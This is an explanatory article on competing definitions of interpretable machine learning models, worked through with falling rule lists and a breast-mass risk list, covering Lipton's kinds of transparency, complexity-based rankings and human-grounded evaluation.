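# Interpretable models: competing definitions and the case of falling rule lists

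## Rule lists, decision trees and the demand for models people can read

In machine learning, an interpretable model is a predictive model whose workings a person can understand. Researchers usually call decision trees, point-scoring systems and short lists of if-then rules interpretable, but not most neural networks, and they disagree about what makes a model interpretable. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe transparency as a broad aim with several interpretations that sometimes overlap. One candidate for an interpretable model is the falling rule list, an ordered list of if-then rules in which the predicted risk never rises from one rule to the next. Wang and Rudin (2015) introduced it in *Falling Rule Lists* with hospitals in mind, where staff want to find the patients in most danger first.

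### Learning from past cases

A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed number of classes. The classifiers here have two, such as malignant and benign for a breast mass, or readmitted within a month and not readmitted for a discharged patient. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from a table of past cases, where each row holds a case's inputs (such as the patient's age and the shape of the mass) and its outcome. Many classifiers produce a probability instead of a class, and the people who use them choose the cut-off. That choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, and gives 10% as a common cut-off for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. A surgeon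 who uses this cut-off accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one warranted by a malignant tumor.

The training data are the cases that the algorithm learns from. Good results on these cases are weak evidence that it will work on new ones, since a lookup table that stored every past patient would be right about all of them and have no answer for the next. Researchers therefore hold some cases back as test data. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. A harder test uses patients from another place or period. Researchers developed ADNEX from the records of 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women who joined between 2015 and 2019.

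The score that matters most in what follows is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is possible to understand it without the curve. Take every pair of cases in which one is positive (malignant, for example) and the other negative, and count how often the classifier gave the higher probability to the positive one:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

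Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 on the 894 women. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so a classifier can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change its AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible cut-off for surgery. AUROC therefore does not measure how well the probabilities match the observed frequencies, which statisticians call calibration.

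### Two kinds of black box

A black box is a model whose inner workings people cannot inspect or follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes two kinds. Some are functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be. Others are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can see them.

A model can be secret without being too complicated to understand. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, estimates the chance that someone will be arrested again after release. Experts designed it without using a standard learning algorithm. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks it would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. If so, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret. Publishing the millions of numbers inside a large neural network, by contrast,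 would not make the network interpretable.

The secrecy does not seem to buy accuracy either. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares COMPAS with short lists of if-then rules from an algorithm called CORELS, on the task of predicting a new offense within two years. Averaged over ten test sets, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, with standard deviations of nearly two percentage points, so the two are level. (Neither is very good.)

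### Rules, trees, sets and lists

A rule has an "if" part and a "then" part. Chen (2017), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, calls the "if" part the antecedent. An antecedent may join several conditions with "and", and a case satisfies it only by meeting all of them. The "then" part is a prediction, either a class or a probability. A rule's support is the number of training cases it decides.

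Rules can be combined in several ways. A decision tree begins with one question, and each answer determines the next question until the path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. A rule set is an unordered collection of rules. In the simplest kind, every rule predicts "positive", and a case counts as positive if it meets any rule's antecedent. If the rules can make different predictions, the set also needs a way to resolve conflicts.

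A rule list settles them by order. The reader starts at the top, stops at the first rule whose antecedent the case meets, and takes that rule's prediction. Whatever reaches the end gets the prediction of the default rule, the final "else". Computer scientists also call this a decision list, the name it had when Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced it. Rivest's definition is a sequence of pairs

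(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)

where each f is an antecedent, each v is 0 or 1, and the last antecedent is always true. The prediction for a case x is vⱼ, where j is the smallest number for which x meets fⱼ. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) still defines decision lists this way, with an empty last antecedent that applies to every case.

Rivest's aim was to find a large class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, not to make models readable. The paper proves that lists with at most k conditions per rule can express everything that trees of depth k can, and more. Its remarks on the form of lists are still useful. In a list, a "yes" always leads straight to a prediction, so the structure is simpler than a tree's, though each question may be more complicated. Rivest also suggests reading a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions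 come first. For example, if an animal is a penguin, it does not fly; else if it is a bird, it flies; else it does not.

Rudin prints a list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- **If** the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
- **Else if** the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
- **Else if** the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
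- **Else** predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with five priors is too old for the first rule. He is the right age for the second, but five priors is over its limit of three. He meets the third rule, which predicts arrest. A 19-year-old man with the same record meets the first rule, so his priors don't affect the prediction.

The order of the three rules in this list does not affect its predictions, because all three predict arrest. Reordering them would change only which rule decides a case, so the list is equivalent to an unordered rule set. Order matters when the rules make different predictions, as they nearly always do when the predictions are probabilities.

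### The breast-mass list

The running example from here on is a list that Wang and Rudin learned in 35 seconds on a laptop. They used the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mammographic Mass* (2007), a public table of 961 breast masses that radiologists at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg found on mammograms between 2003 and 2006. Of these, 445 were malignant and 516 benign. About 70% of the biopsies prompted by mammograms turn out to be unnecessary, so a doctor has good reason to want a risk estimate before ordering one.

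| | Antecedent | Risk of malignancy | Support | Malignant masses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If | irregular shape and age ≥ 60 | 85.22% | 230 | 196 |
| 2. Else if | spiculated margin and age ≥ 45 | 78.13% | 64 | 50 |
| 3. Else if | ill-defined margin and age ≥ 60 | 69.23% | 39 | 27 |
| 4. Else if | irregular shape | 63.40% | 153 | 97 |
| 5. Else if | lobular shape and density ≥ 2 | 39.68% | 63 | 25 |
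| 6. Else if | round shape and age ≥ 60 | 26.09% | 46 | 12 |
| 7. Else | (everyone left) | 10.38% | 366 | 38 |

The last column, which is not in the original, multiplies risk by support. Every product is a whole number (to within rounding), and the total is exactly 445. Each percentage is therefore the share of malignant masses among the training cases that the rule decided. The second decimal place means very little, since the third rule decided 39 masses and one more malignant mass among them would have raised its risk by about two and a half points.

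The margin is the edge of the mass, and a spiculated margin has spikes radiating from it. Density is coded from 1 for high density to 4 for fat-containing, so "density ≥ 2" picks out the masses that are *not* of high density. Wang and Rudin describe the irregular shape in the first rule as a biopsy result, but this must be a mistake, because according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, radiologists describe shape, margin and density from the image. Shape is missing for 31 cases and density for 76. The supports add up to 961, so no case was dropped, and a mass with no recorded shape presumably fails every condition about shape and may end up further down the list than it would have if its shape had been recorded.

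The first of two invented patients is 52, and her mass has an irregular shape, a spiculated margin and low density. The shape fits rule 1, but she is too young for it. Rule 2 requires a spiculated margin and an age of at least 45. She meets both conditions, so her estimated risk is 78.13%. Her mass also fits rule 4, which would have put her risk at 63.40%, but only the first matching rule counts.

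The second patient is 50, with a round mass that has a smooth, well-marked edge. Her mass lacks the shape or margin that each of rules 1 to 5 requires. It has the right shape for rule 6, but she is too young to meet that rule, so the default rule applies and gives her a risk of 10.38%. At 61 she would have met rule 6 and had a risk of 26.09%. Her case took six checks, compared with two for the first patient.

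The words "else if" restrict rule 4 to irregular masses that did not meet any of the first three rules. Leaving aside the few records with no age, its full condition is an irregular shape, an age under 60, and either an age under 45 or a margin that is not spiculated. The 63.40% is the risk for that group. The risk for irregular masses in general is higher, since rules 1 and 4 together cover 383 of them, of which 293 (77%) were malignant. A reader who quotes rule 4 alone will therefore get the risk wrong. Moving it to the top of the list would not help, because every irregular mass would then stop there and the present first rule would never apply.

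The AUROC can also be calculated by hand from the table. There are 445 × 516 = 229,620 pairs of one malignant and one benign mass. The list gives the malignant mass a higher risk in 79% of these pairs, a lower risk in 9% and the same risk in 12%. Ties are common because the list has only seven risk values. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.85, but this is measured on the same masses that were used to set the percentages. Wang and Rudin report a fairer figure for falling rule lists on this dataset, an average of 0.82 in five-fold cross-validation. Although the list ranks the masses well, it does not separate them cleanly, since 38 of the 445 malignant masses are in the bottom row.

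### Why people want to read a model

One reason to want a readable model is to catch mistakes. Rudin describes a neural network for x-ray images that had come to rely on the word "portable" in the picture, which identifies the type of x-ray machine, not anything in the patient's body. Rudin holds that this fault would never have gone unnoticed in an interpretable model. That seems a little strong, since the network's own developers did notice it, but a line reading "if the machine is portable" would have been hard to miss.

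People also want to be able to contest a decision. COMPAS can require more than 130 entries, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, Rudin estimates that more than half of all forms will contain an error. (If the errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.) A defendant who cannot see how the entries produce the score will struggle to show that an error affected it. The score also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

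Readable models are also convenient. Doctors already use hand-made scores that they can add up without a calculator, and Wang and Rudin imagine falling rule lists on laminated cards for physicians in poor countries. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue for readable models in high-stakes work but see little need for them in advertising, or where a person can check and correct the output afterwards.

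All of these reasons assume that people can read the model, and researchers who work with rules often take that for granted. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) open *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* by stating that systems built on if-then rules "readily offer interpretability". Two sentences later, they fault existing rule-learning algorithms for falling short on the qualities that ensure interpretability, such as having few rules and covering many cases. The if-then form is apparently not enough, since a list of four hundred rules would also be hard to read. This raises the questions of what people mean when they call a model interpretable, and whether a particular restriction on the form, such as making the risks fall from top to bottom, makes a list easier to use.

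## Interpretability as a property of the model

Some definitions of interpretability concern only the model: its size, its parts or how its training works. The best-known set comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton thinks the word covers several ideas and sorts them under two questions: "How does the model work?", which concerns three kinds of transparency, and "What else can the model tell me?", which concerns post hoc explanation. Researchers still use the scheme. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sixteen methods it compares by Lipton's three kinds of transparency.

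### Three kinds of transparency

Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters (the numbers set during training, such as the percentages in the breast-mass list) and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton does not define "reasonable", but thinks that human limits keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a factor of a thousand separates one minute from about seventeen hours. The breast-mass list is simulatable under any reading of "reasonable" because it has only eleven conditions and seven percentages, and no patient needs more than six checks.

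Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The breast-mass list meets this standard because its inputs are familiar to doctors and its percentages are simple shares. However, rule 4's 63.40% makes sense only together with the rules above it. Lipton finds a similar weakness in linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

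Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. Lipton's example is again the linear model, for which researchers understand how the error changes with the weights and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

The breast-mass list does badly by this standard. Wang and Rudin found it by simulated annealing, a random search that repeatedly alters the current list (by swapping two rules, or adding, removing or replacing one) and sometimes accepts a worse list to avoid getting stuck. Their 35-second search does not prove that the list is the best one, and a second run could produce a different list. CORELS, the algorithm behind the Broward County list, proves that its list is optimal among those it can build from its candidate rules. This difference is not visible in the two finished lists. Such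 proofs can also take much longer to compute. Billa and colleagues found that an algorithm for provably optimal trees took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree algorithms.

Later authors often define "algorithmic transparency" differently. Two surveys, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), define it as the ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output. The breast-mass list easily meets this definition, so whether it is "algorithmically transparent" depends on which definition one uses.

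### Explanations after the fact

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training and does not necessarily show how the model works. It may be a sentence of text, a map of the pixels that most affect a prediction, or a set of similar past cases ("this tumor looks like these other tumors"). The attraction is that developers can choose their most accurate model and explain it later.

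An after-the-fact explanation may be plausible but false. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and a second model learns to imitate explanations given by human players. This training does not require the second model's explanations to match how the first model chose its moves. Lipton adds that people are interpretable only through such explanations, because nobody can trace how a doctor's brain arrives at a diagnosis.

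In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) present Lipton's two questions alongside Rudin's terminology. Rudin uses "interpretable" only for models that people can understand as they stand, and "explainable" for black boxes with explanations added. The breast-mass list needs no added explanation. A patient's figure is 78.13% because she met the second rule and not the first.

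### Four hard cases

In Lipton's sense of the terms, the three kinds of transparency are distinct properties, not grades of one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* treats them as grades, with every simulatable model also decomposable and every decomposable model also algorithmically transparent. The breast-mass list is a counterexample because it is simulatable and decomposable but not algorithmically transparent, and the kinds differ more in harder cases. The table splits simulatability in two, as Lipton suggests, because the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can be very different.

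| Model | Can a person take in the whole? | Can a person work out one prediction? | Do the parts have a meaning? | Does training come with guarantees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-mass list | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Tree with a billion nodes | no | yes | yes | usually not |
| Linear model with 5,000 inputs | no | no | yes | yes, with a penalty on large weights |
| Neural network with two hidden units | yes | yes | no | no |
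| Nearest neighbours, large dataset | no | no | partly | yes |
| Three rules about unexplained scores | yes | yes | no | depends on the algorithm |

A person can follow one case through a balanced decision tree with a billion nodes in a few minutes, because the case meets only about 29 questions on its way to a leaf. Reading the whole tree at one node per second would take 32 years. Someone who follows a single path learns why this patient got this prediction, but not whether the tree treats older patients sensibly in general. Each node still has a plain meaning, so the tree is decomposable. With a rule list, however, a person has to check a case that meets no antecedent against every rule, so applying a list of a billion rules to that case would take as long as reading the list.

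Even the 29 answers may be a poor explanation. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof that a path in a tree can test any number of inputs that turn out not to matter for the prediction.

**A large linear model beside a small neural network.** A linear model with 5,000 inputs needs 5,000 multiplications and about as many additions, which would take a person almost fourteen hours at five seconds each. In a neural network with three inputs and two hidden units, each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative total with zero. The output combines the two results in much the same way. This takes under two minutes at the same speed, so only the neural network is simulatable. But its hidden units need not stand for anything a doctor could name, whereas each weight in the linear model shows how strongly one input counts (subject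 to the trouble with flu and vaccination). This is why Lipton denies that linear models, rule systems or trees are interpretable in themselves.

Lipton doesn't mention that the linear model's guarantee of a unique solution can fail when there are more inputs than patients. If a hospital has 5,000 inputs and only 961 patients, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and training has a unique solution only if the developers add something like a penalty on large weights. Lipton does point out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to keep up with deep networks, which can work from nearly raw data. The weights on those inputs don't help explain the model if nobody understands the inputs.

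The nearest-neighbours method stores every training case and assigns a new case the majority class among the *k* most similar stored cases. Training only stores the data, so the same data always give the same model, which is why Billa and colleagues list the method under algorithmic transparency. The procedure is easy to describe but slow to carry out by hand. At half a minute per comparison, a person would need about eight hours to compare one new patient's mass with the 961 breast masses.

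The stored cases are real patients and easy to understand, but the measure of similarity is harder, since someone has to decide how many years of age count as much as the difference between a round and an irregular mass. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call it overly simplistic to regard the method as "self-interpretable", because looking at the neighbours helps little when each has hundreds or thousands of inputs. In their example, the nearest neighbour of a 784-pixel image of a handwritten 4 is another 4, which is reassuring but does not reveal that changing 13 particular pixels would make the model predict a 9.

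Similar past cases also count as a post hoc explanation when they accompany a neural network's prediction, whereas a nearest-neighbour model uses them to make the prediction. The doctor might see the same three tumors on the screen either way, so the display alone is not enough to tell which of Lipton's two questions applies.

Suppose a short rule list uses two unexplained scores. It gives a risk of 80% if score A is above 7, else 40% if score B is above 3, else 5%. Anyone can apply the list in seconds, but nobody can explain what it means, and Lipton's definition of decomposability rules out models with anonymous inputs. The list is therefore also a counterexample to the first step of the 2019 survey's nesting, that every simulatable model is decomposable. The nesting could be defended by requiring that a person be able to reason about a simulatable model, not just operate it. That would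 make the first step true by definition, but it would give up Lipton's fairly clear test of whether a person can work through the steps.

If score A came from COMPAS, whether the model is simulatable would also depend on whether the score's calculation counts as part of the model. The three lines are simulatable on their own, but the calculation is secret, so a model that includes it is not. The breast-mass list has a mild version of this problem, because "spiculated margin" is a radiologist's judgment and nobody can write out all the steps behind it. It seems acceptable as an input because radiologists know what the words mean. Many patients do not, so it is hard to see decomposability as a property of the model alone.

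### Form without content

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, draw the line differently. They define interpretability as the ability to understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. It belongs mainly to the model's form and is "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". Explainability is a second step, in which a scientist connects what the model does with existing knowledge of the field. (This is not Rudin's use of the word.)

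Their example is Newton's law of gravity:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable with the real value of G and with G = 1. Either way, a reader can see from the formula that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. However, special values, such as zero, can make a model simpler.

This definition has the advantage of allowing a model to be perfectly clear and wrong. If someone changed the 85.22% in the breast-mass list to 12%, a doctor would reject the list, but it would be no harder to follow. The list of unexplained scores also counts as interpretable but not explainable. Gambhir and colleagues give an example from astronomy, the formulas for how density varies inside a halo of dark matter. Astronomers know exactly how each parameter changes the curve, but they cannot explain why halos have that shape. Lipton's decomposability does not separate the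 two issues, since an "intuitive explanation" of a parameter could be about its role in the formula or about the world.

The definition depends partly on circumstances outside the model. Gambhir and colleagues also hold that nobody can interpret a model without access to it, however simple it is. Publishing COMPAS would then make it interpretable without changing its form. They call their ranking of models subjective because the designer or user decides what they can interpret. They place ensembles of decision trees, which combine the predictions of many trees, toward the interpretable end, but according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, such ensembles lose every kind of transparency. Form alone does not settle this disagreement, and the number of trees surely matters.

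Falling rule lists raise a further difficulty because the falling constraint applies to the percentages, not to the antecedents. If the values make no difference to interpretability, then swapping the first and last percentages in the breast-mass list would leave it just as interpretable, although the patients in most danger would no longer be at the top. Anyone who thinks the order matters has to count the constraint as part of the form. Wang and Rudin's mathematics allows this. They set the odds for each rule equal to the odds for the next rule down, multiplied by a factor of at least 1, so no choice of parameters can make the risk rise down the list.

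### Ranking models by computation

Billa and colleagues did not try to measure interpretability, on the grounds that no objective measure is generally accepted. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, offers a candidate measure. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) ranks classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions.

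The breast-mass list can illustrate three of these questions. A risk above 50% counts here as a prediction of "malignant", and the example is the 52-year-old woman whose mass has an irregular shape, a spiculated margin and low density.

- **What is the smallest change that would reverse the prediction?** No change to a single input is enough. Two are: with a round shape and a smooth margin, she would fall through to the default rule.
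- **What is the smallest sufficient reason?** This is the smallest set of her inputs that guarantees the prediction whatever the others are. The answer is her irregular shape alone, because every irregular mass meets one of the first four rules, and all four predict "malignant". Yet the rule that decided her case mentions only margin and age.
- **How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give "malignant"?** If only her age is known, there are 80 combinations of the dataset's four shapes, five margins and four densities. The list predicts "malignant" for 32 of them.

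For a given question, Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more "c-interpretable" than another if the question falls in a lower complexity class for the first than for the second. More exactly, the question for the first class of models must lie in some complexity class K₁, the question for the second must be at least as hard as everything in K₂, and K₁ must be strictly smaller than K₂. Their results cover models with yes/no inputs and outputs:

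| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete counting problems are even harder. If these beliefs are right, neural networks come last, or tie for last, on every question, which agrees with the usual opinion.

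Trees and linear models, on the other hand, trade places. To find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model, a computer ranks the inputs by how strongly each one supports the prediction and keeps just enough from the top. This fails in a tree, because the effect of an input depends on the branch. Counting is easy in a tree, since the leaves divide up the possible cases without overlap and a computer can add them up. In a linear model it is as hard as counting the ways to pack a bag without exceeding a weight limit. (An approximate count is easy for linear models, though, so their disadvantage here is smaller than the table suggests.)

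Later researchers have extended the ranking. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) adds questions about a model's overall logic to the earlier ones about single predictions. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that a computer can efficiently explain an ensemble of a few trees, but not an ensemble of a few linear models. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* shows that some explanations are harder to compute for rule lists than for trees.

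These rankings are precise, and they describe models rather than readers. They measure how much computation is needed in the worst case as models grow, which has little bearing on a model as small as the breast-mass list. Its rules distinguish only three age bands, so there are 240 kinds of patient, and a computer can answer any of the three questions by checking every kind. At the other extreme, the tree with a billion nodes belongs to a class that ranks well, because a computer can easily add up half a billion leaves.

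Worst cases can also be rare. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient reason for nearest neighbours is NP-hard, then compute explanations for datasets with hundreds of inputs and thousands of cases in under two minutes. They also find that, for a fixed number of neighbours, the smallest change is easy to compute with straight-line distance but NP-complete if distance is the sum of the differences in each input. This switch seems unlikely to make the model much less readable to a person.

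Barceló and colleagues call the questions in their 2020 paper "post-hoc", so their ranking is more about what other information people can get from a model than about whether they can follow its steps. An answer that is quick to compute may still be unhelpful, since the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model with 5,000 inputs might contain 2,000 of them. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. They compared their ranking with what researchers commonly say about trees, linear models and neural networks, but did not test how well people understand these models.

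## Interpretability as what a person can understand or do

Other definitions make interpretability depend on what a person understands about a model or manages to do with it, so examining the model alone is not enough to tell whether it is interpretable.

### Three definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the loosest definition in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Starting from a dictionary entry, they define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. Miller (2019) defines it as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision, wording that Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, say Miller adopted from Biran and Cotton. For Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently, according to Barbiero,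 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. Been Kim co-wrote the first and third definitions, so they may not be rivals.

The three definitions require different things of a radiologist who uses the breast-mass list. For the 52-year-old woman with the irregular, spiculated mass, whose risk is 78.13%, the list meets the first definition if the radiologist reads the second rule and understands it as a statement about spiky masses in women of 45 and over. The definition doesn't specify how to check this. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive" and want experiments to fill the gap.

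It is much easier to check whether a person can predict the list's output. The radiologist gets descriptions of fifty new masses and writes down the figure the list would give for each. The list passes if the figures are right and the work doesn't take too long.

Miller's definition requires the radiologist to say what made the figure 78.13%. Sokol and Flach, citing Miller, report that people tend to prefer explanations that contrast what happened with something else. The list makes it easy to answer "why 78.13% and not 63.40%?" The answer is the margin, since with a smooth margin the patient would have fallen through to rule 4. "Why is her risk above 50%?" is harder to answer. No change to a single input would bring the risk below 50%, so the usual test for a cause (would the result have been different without it?) does not pick out any one input. Sokol and Flach would reserve the word "cause"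 for models of what causes what in the world. The list shows what moved the prediction, which may have nothing to do with what made the mass malignant.

Some cases satisfy one definition and fail another. A clerk can predict every output of the short list about unexplained scores A and B, but nobody has presented that list in terms the clerk understands. A patient who hears only that her mass has a spiky edge and that she is over 45 may understand the decision about her and still be unable to predict the figure for the next patient. A radiologist who has worked with a neural network for years might be able to guess its output nearly every time without knowing what in the image produces it. A fluent but false explanation of a black box could arguably meet the first definition, at least if "explain" does not imply telling the truth, but it would fail the other two because the reader would name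 the wrong cause and make wrong predictions.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the tests into three levels. The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real job. For the breast-mass list, radiologists would decide which patients need a biopsy, some with the list and some without, and the researchers would count unnecessary biopsies and missed cancers. More radiologists might take part if the task were shortened. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the list compared with explanations written by people, because a list that helps less than a colleague's note is of little use. This level gives the strongest evidence but is the most expensive.

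In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They can be lay volunteers, who are cheaper and easier to find than radiologists. Researchers might show them two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, the volunteers see an explanation and an input and work out the model's output, whether or not that output is medically correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Forward simulation more or less tests interpretability as Kim, Khanna and Koyejo define it, and counterfactual simulation comes close to testing Miller's definition.

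Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers pick a proxy, such as the number of rules, and show that their algorithm does well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite Wang and Rudin's paper on falling rule lists as an example of the proxy approach, in which researchers declare a class of models interpretable and then look for the best model in it.

A proxy for interpretability needs evidence from human subjects to support it. As Doshi-Velez and Kim point out, a researcher who advertises a shorter list is assuming that somebody has already shown with human subjects that shorter lists are better. That means showing that the relevant people do the relevant job better with the shorter list. The relationship also has to hold for the lengths being compared. Cutting a list from 400 rules to 200 leaves it unreadable, and cutting one from seven to six may make no noticeable difference.

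The relationship also has to hold when an algorithm optimizes for the proxy. An algorithm that minimizes the number of rules can compensate with longer antecedents, so a proxy that worked for ordinary lists may fail for lists built to score well on it. Rule count also leaves out every other property of a list. For example, the breast-mass list would still have seven rules if unexplained scores replaced every shape and margin.

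Comparing different kinds of model is harder still. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how a model with few inputs compares with one that relies on a few typical cases. A typical case holds far more information than a single condition, so counting each as one doesn't make the models comparable. They suggest counting "cognitive chunks", the units in which a person takes in an explanation, but a phrase such as "spiculated margin" is a single chunk only for someone with medical training.

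They advise matching the test to the claim. A claim that rule lists help doctors should be tested with doctors, but counting rules can be enough for a paper about a faster search for short lists.

### Interpretability as agreement between two routes

Barbiero and colleagues complain that the existing definitions don't tell anyone how to build an interpretable model. They propose a formal one, which they call inference equivariance. It has these parts:

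- **The model, m**, takes an input x in the computer's codes and returns a coded output, m(x).
- **The user's own inference, h**, takes a description in human terms and returns an answer in human terms.
- **The translation, τ**, turns codes into human terms, for inputs and outputs alike.

There are then two routes from a coded input to an answer in words. One runs the model and translates the result. The other translates the input and lets the user work out the answer. The model is interpretable to that user, through that translation, if both routes agree for every possible input:

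τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Barbiero and colleagues use an idea of translation that comes from logic, where one theory is interpretable in another if some translation turns every theorem of the first into a theorem of the second.

A small invented list shows how the definition works. Each patient has a three-digit code. The first digit is 1 if the mass is irregular, the second is 1 if its margin is spiculated, and the third is 1 if she is 60 or over. The model's rules are:

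- **If** the first and third digits are both 1, output 2.
- **Else if** the second digit is 1, output 1.
- **Else** output 0.

In the translation, 2 means "high risk", 1 means "medium" and 0 means "low". The doctor in this example knows all three rules but checks the margin first because spikes are easy to notice, which in effect swaps the first two rules.

| Code | Patient in words | Run the model, then translate | Translate, then ask the doctor |
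|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | regular shape, no spikes, under 60 | low | low |
| 001 | regular shape, no spikes, 60 or over | low | low |
| 010 | regular shape, spikes, under 60 | medium | medium |
| 011 | regular shape, spikes, 60 or over | medium | medium |
| 100 | irregular shape, no spikes, under 60 | low | low |
| 101 | irregular shape, no spikes, 60 or over | high | high |
| 110 | irregular shape, spikes, under 60 | medium | medium |
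| 111 | irregular shape, spikes, 60 or over | **high** | **medium** |

The routes agree in seven of the eight rows and disagree in the last, so the list is not completely interpretable to this doctor. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree and would call it partially interpretable. One of the doctor's colleagues reads from the top and agrees with the model in every row, so the same list is completely interpretable to that colleague. The doctor's one mismatch concerns a patient in the highest-risk group, whose danger the doctor underestimates, but the definition does not account for how common or harmful a mismatch is.

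Errors can also come from misreading a list's codes. In rule 5 of the real breast-mass list, a larger density number means a less dense mass. A doctor who assumes the opposite can follow every rule correctly and still get the wrong answer. For a 50-year-old with a dense, smooth-edged, lobular mass, this doctor would arrive at 39.68%, while the list gives 10.38%.

Agreement also does not guarantee that the user has understood the codes. In the invented list, shape and age matter only in combination. Someone who read the first digit as age and the third as shape would therefore give the right answer in all eight rows but have false beliefs about half the patients. Barbiero and colleagues call this kind of error a reasoning shortcut, and note that ruling it out requires additional information about what the inputs mean.

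Barbiero and colleagues say that their definition captures the one by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo. It includes the requirement "correctly" but omits "efficiently", since nothing in the equation limits how long the user may take. They accept that any function is in principle interpretable, given a suitable user and translation, and add that not every user will find it easy to understand.

Checking the definition in full soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Agreement on the training cases does not guarantee agreement on new ones, so a direct check has to cover every possible combination of inputs, and each extra yes/no input doubles the number of combinations. Three inputs give eight cases, but a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that compared a billion cases per second would need 40 trillion years, and the user would also have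 to answer every case. (The number of cases is smaller than the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, although Barbiero and colleagues say it is larger. An image of 266 pixels would be enough to exceed that estimate.)

Their solution is to replace the raw inputs with a few concepts that contain everything relevant to the prediction. If ten yes/no concepts can replace a hundred pixels, 1,024 checks are enough. In the breast-mass data, radiologists have already done something similar by reducing each mammogram to a shape, a margin and a density. At half a minute each, a doctor could check the list's 240 kinds of patient in two hours. However, this only tests whether the doctor understands the list. It doesn't test the step from the image to the word "spiculated", and the descriptions may well have lost something relevant to the prediction.

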